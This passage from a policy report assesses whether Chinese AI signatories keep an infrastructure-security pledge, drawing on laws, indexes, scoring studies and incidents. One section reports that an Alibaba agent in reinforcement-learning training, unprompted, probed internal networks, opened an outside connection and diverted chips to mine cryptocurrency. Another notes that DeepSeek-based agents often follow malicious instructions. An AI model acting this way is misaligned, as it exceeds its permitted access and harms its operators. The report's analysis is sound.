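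The AIIA's security tests of cloud providers are the most directly relevant to Commitment IV, but they are narrow. A provider can offer a safe way to run OpenClaw while leaving other parts of its cloud poorly protected.

In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, with Wei Kai of CAICT among the vice-chairs. It also published a 90-page report on agents that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. Six of these are priorities for the next year or two, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). If TC260 keeps to that schedule, companies will have detailed standards for securing agents while the pledge's sentence on infrastructure stays as it was in 2024.

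### How much credit the pledge can take

The overlap with law makes follow-through on the pledge hard to measure. If Baidu showed that it keeps six months of logs and has an emergency plan, it would be keeping part of its pledge, but the law requires both anyway. Moonshot and China Unicom, which have not signed, have the same legal duties. Signing may still have led a company to take those duties more seriously, but showing this would require comparing its practice with what it did before signing, or with similar companies that did not sign.

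GB/T 45958-2025 shows that Chinese experts have agreed on how to secure an AI computing platform, but it does not show whether Huawei's platform meets their advice. A dated certificate from an independent assessor for a named system would be evidence. Repeated penetration tests on systems that the law does not require a company to assess would also be evidence, and would be the best sign that the pledge itself had changed what the company does.

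| Duty | Already required by law | Voluntary standard or guidance | Rests on the pledge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor and protect | Monitoring, six months of logs, protection against intrusion, graded protection | GB/T 45958-2025, TC260's chip guide, CAICT's deployment advice | Almost nothing |
| Run regular penetration tests | Repair of known flaws; yearly assessments for critical infrastructure and level 3 systems, not always with a simulated attack | Assessment methods under graded protection | Regular tests of other systems, and new tests when a system changes |
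| Prepare for incidents | An emergency plan; reports within one or four hours for serious incidents; a later analysis | TC260's emergency response guide for generative AI | Almost nothing |

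## What outside assessments and security incidents show

Several outside groups have graded signatories on AI safety, based mostly on how their models behave and what the companies publish. Outsiders have a much harder time seeing whether a company monitors its servers, tests them and fixes the problems it finds. A handful of security incidents provide more evidence about that than the grades do.

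### Failing grades, mostly for other things

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine AI companies, including three signatories: Zhipu (under its international name, Z.ai), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a company survey. Of the three signatories, only Zhipu answered the survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each covering the areas they knew.

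Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud received a D- overall, and DeepSeek received an F. Zhipu and DeepSeek both received a D in the previous edition. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also received Fs.

| Area graded | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Bearing on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | Rewards for outsiders who report flaws, mainly flaws in model behaviour |
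| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | A record of incidents, including security incidents |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | Quotes Commitment IV |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | Monitoring of models during internal use |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | Little |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | Reporting of serious incidents to governments |

The institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Instead, it looks at how companies assess the hacking risks their models create. A company could do badly on that measure and still protect its servers well.

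Commitment IV does appear in the material that the experts received. The Future of Life Institute quotes its sentence on penetration tests under "risk modeling", which means working out how a model could cause serious harm, although the commitment is about preventing break-ins. The experts also received a note that the Chinese commitments are "just for reference". The companies gained a little credit for signing, though one expert dismissed the commitments as generic. The index does not score whether any company kept Commitment IV.

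HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark, tests whether models refuse harmful requests and avoid bias. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 scored 0.98 out of 1, just ahead of the models tested from OpenAI (0.97) and Anthropic (0.96). DeepSeek's model scored 0.80. The benchmark doesn't measure infrastructure security, so Qwen's score would be the same even if the server running it had no password.

Zhipu's survey answers are more useful, because they touch on incident response, where CAICT's report had no example from any signatory. Zhipu told the institute that it had:

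- a written emergency plan for AI safety incidents, with a threshold for starting it, a named commander and a duty roster around the clock;
- held at least one live drill in the past 12 months;
- tested its ability to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and to restrict a model's abilities quickly;
- set up a 24-hour procedure for contacting government agencies.

This matches the promise of emergency procedures and clear responsibility quite closely, and the drill goes beyond it. But Zhipu ticked prepared answers and attached no documents, and the institute says it has to assume that companies answer truthfully. The questions also concern AI safety incidents in general. Restoring an earlier version helps when a new model misbehaves, but not when someone has already copied the weights.

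### Judgements about different promises

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, covers six Chinese developers that have signed the Commitments (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Zhipu) and one that has not, Moonshot. Remler, a former US State Department adviser, assesses what their AI systems can do, how the developers designed them and where they are vulnerable. He also interviewed experts and held a roundtable. His stated concern is US national security.

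Remler's concern involves a different idea of security from the one in Commitment IV. He argues that Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services, so that "any company can function as an instrument of state power". Commitment IV is meant to keep intruders out and offers no protection against a government that the company must let in, so a signatory could comply fully without easing his concern.

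Remler reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than their American counterparts to follow malicious instructions. This matters to anyone who lets such an agent read email or run programs. But the weakness is in the model, so it remains even when an American company runs the model in a well-guarded data centre. Testing for it therefore belongs under Commitment II. Remler also wants the US Commerce Department to set out how cloud providers should test models from developers they don't trust. Such tests would protect the providers' customers but would reveal nothing about the security of servers in Hangzhou.

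Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. They said this in a single sentence and did not discuss each company individually. In mid-2026, Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it had not published a safety framework, so it had still not kept the central promise of the commitments.

This judgement doesn't establish whether companies are keeping Commitment IV. Only three of the 22 signatories made the Seoul promise, so it leaves out Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek. A company could also break the Seoul promise by not publishing a framework even though it tests its servers every month, or publish an excellent framework and leave a database open. Still, the judgement makes it harder to assume that these three companies keep voluntary promises in general, which is a fair reason to ask them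 for evidence. The article describes compliance by Chinese developers more broadly as something still to watch.

### How a pledge like this could be scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored a comparable set of promises in the United States. They examined eight commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. None of the companies is Chinese, but one commitment concerns the security of model weights.

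The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the commitments themselves. They scored each company only on what it had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company got one point for an indicator if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the 24.4% on which they disagreed. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers blame much of it on vague wording in the commitments.

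Three indicators cover the security of model weights: keeping the weights in a secure environment, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. Companies scored worse on weight security than on any of the other seven commitments. The average was 17%, compared with 53% for the commitments as a whole, and 11 companies scored zero. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each met two of the three indicators.

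The paper also gives the average as 22.9%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data analysis company, which has full marks in the detailed tables but is listed among the zeros in the text. Because the average covers only 16 companies and three indicators, this one discrepancy moves it by six points, though it is low either way.

Commitment IV would be fairly easy to score this way. Scorers could draw questions from its text, such as whether a company monitors its deployed systems, runs regular penetration tests, reports the flaws it finds and assigns responsibility for incidents. Most signatories would probably score badly under the rule on evidence. iFlytek would earn no points for the penetration tests that CAICT describes, because CAICT is a third party. It would have to publish its own account. Zhipu might earn points for its emergency plan if the scorers accepted survey answers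 that another organisation had published.

Such scoring can be criticized for penalizing companies that keep quiet about security, since they may have good reason to. Wang and colleagues partly accept this criticism. They note that companies never promised to publish most of this information, and that complete openness about how a company protects its weights could weaken the protection. But they argue that some disclosure must be possible, because at least one company met each indicator.

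That answer works for the kind of fact they were scoring. Anthropic got its point on insider threats because its published policy indicates that it has a programme for them, and disclosing that hardly helps a thief. But the objection does mean that a zero shows only that the company has not shown the practice, and readers of a table of percentages can easily take it to mean that the company has not done it. For Commitment IV the error could be large, since big cloud companies must do a great deal of security work that they never describe in public.

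The study recommends that commitments state what would count as fulfilment, differ according to a company's role, and be verifiable by the public. These recommendations apply to China's Commitment IV, which defines no test of fulfilment and is the same for a phone maker as for a cloud provider.

The White House created no mechanism for following up its commitments, and the researchers suggest that companies should report six months after signing on what they have done. The Chinese scheme seems stronger on verification because CAICT published practices after about seven months, but it didn't clearly link each promise to what each company did. Anthropic has a web page that lists its voluntary commitments with the matching actions. Wang and colleagues recommend it as a model but warn that such a page doesn't prove the actions were sufficient.

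### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek signed the Commitments, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could access without a login. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, it held more than a million records, including users' conversations with the chatbot in readable form, system logs, and keys that programs use to prove their identity. The exposure could also have let an intruder move further into DeepSeek's systems.

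DeepSeek's exposed database is the most direct evidence against any signatory on Commitment IV. It was part of a running service, so it is relevant whether or not the pledge covers training. Wiz found it with little effort, and a routine scan of DeepSeek's own internet addresses should have found it too. The duties to monitor and to test are both meant to catch this kind of mistake. DeepSeek may have made the mistake before it signed, and a few weeks is not long to set up a new security programme, but closing an open database doesn't require one.

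Wiz could find no security contact at DeepSeek, so its researchers emailed many addresses and guessed at employees' LinkedIn profiles. DeepSeek quickly secured the database, within about half an hour of the first messages, but it never replied to Wiz or answered questions from the magazine Wired. The public account of what went wrong is therefore Wiz's, and Wiz can't say why DeepSeek left the database open or what the company changed afterwards. Commitment IV promises improvement after an incident, and DeepSeek may have improved a good deal, but outsiders can't verify this.

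DeepSeek also limited new registrations that month because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks. The Future of Life Institute dates this to January 2026, but the Reuters report it links to is from January 2025, when the chatbot had just become popular. Such an attack is not a sign of neglect, and restricting registrations was a reasonable way to contain it. The company later fixed the related login problems.

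### Alibaba's model that mined cryptocurrency

Alibaba researchers were training an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Without being instructed to, the model probed internal networks, opened a connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside machine, and diverted some chips to mining cryptocurrency. The researchers described the incident in a paper in December 2025, and Forbes reported on it in March 2026.

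Alibaba's firewall raised an alarm about bursts of forbidden outgoing traffic that the research team had not noticed. The bursts repeatedly coincided with particular training sessions. Alibaba, a signatory, therefore had working monitoring on a training system, where the wording of Commitment IV arguably doesn't require any. This is better evidence of monitoring than anything in CAICT's report, because Alibaba's researchers described a real alarm and its cause.

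The incident is also evidence of a security gap, because the training environment gave the model enough access to reach the internal network and the internet, and the behaviour recurred before anyone connected it with the training. A penetration test that treated the model as the attacker might have found the weakness earlier. The experts who graded Alibaba Cloud thought the company had "properly addressed" the matter. Of the incidents at signatories described here, this is the only one where the company itself published an explanation of the cause in any depth.

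### Cases at the edge of the pledge

In October 2024, before the Commitments existed, ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern two months earlier for deliberately interfering with model training in a research project. The company said its commercial products and large models were unaffected, and called online claims of huge losses exaggerated. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan.

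The sabotage happened before anyone had signed the pledge, so it can't count as a breach. ByteDance also signed through Volcano Engine, while the intern worked in a different part of the group. The case is a real example of an insider threat, which penetration tests handle badly. Close monitoring of training jobs might have revealed the sabotage. In its statement, ByteDance addressed the intern's conduct and the scale of the damage, but did not explain which controls had failed or what it had done about them.

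In March 2025 China's national cybersecurity notification centre warned that many people were running models through Ollama without changing its unsafe default settings. It listed leaked data, stolen computing power and interrupted service among the risks, and advised users to restrict access, require a login and install updates. The rush to install DeepSeek's models partly prompted the warning, but DeepSeek neither wrote Ollama nor ran the machines. Most operators were ordinary companies, institutions and individuals who had not signed the commitments. If a signatory ran Ollama without restricting access, that would be a failure of monitoring and protection much like the one involving DeepSeek's database.

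A state cybersecurity centre publicly named Zhipu's chatbot app for collecting more information than users had agreed to. This complaint also falls outside Commitment IV, but for a different reason. It concerns what the company chose to collect and doesn't show that anyone broke into its systems.

### Why a count of incidents would mislead

A break-in doesn't prove that a company had no safeguards, because large companies face constant attacks and even good defences sometimes fail. Mistral, which had the lowest score in the index, confirmed in 2026 that hackers had got in through a contaminated software package. The hackers claimed to have taken 450 collections of its source code and training data. Mistral published a security advisory and said that its core systems and user data were unaffected. Outsiders can learn more from that disclosure than from DeepSeek's silence, although the theft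 may well have done more damage than DeepSeek's open database. A database without a login is better evidence of a company's everyday practice than a skilled attack through a supplier.

The absence of known incidents proves even less, since a signatory without any may have excellent security or monitoring too poor to detect an intrusion. The cases above became public because a security firm looked for problems, researchers wrote a paper, or rumours forced a company to respond. None of these is a reliable route to disclosure. DeepSeek attracted researchers from all over the world in January 2025, but few people outside China have reason to examine Fourth Paradigm or China Telecom's AI subsidiary. Companies must report serious incidents to the authorities, but those reports are not normally public.

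Counting incidents would also reward companies for not reporting them. Alibaba appears in the index's list of incidents largely because its researchers described what their model did. If they had left it out of the paper, the company's record would look better, but other developers would have lost a useful warning about training agents on machines with internet access.
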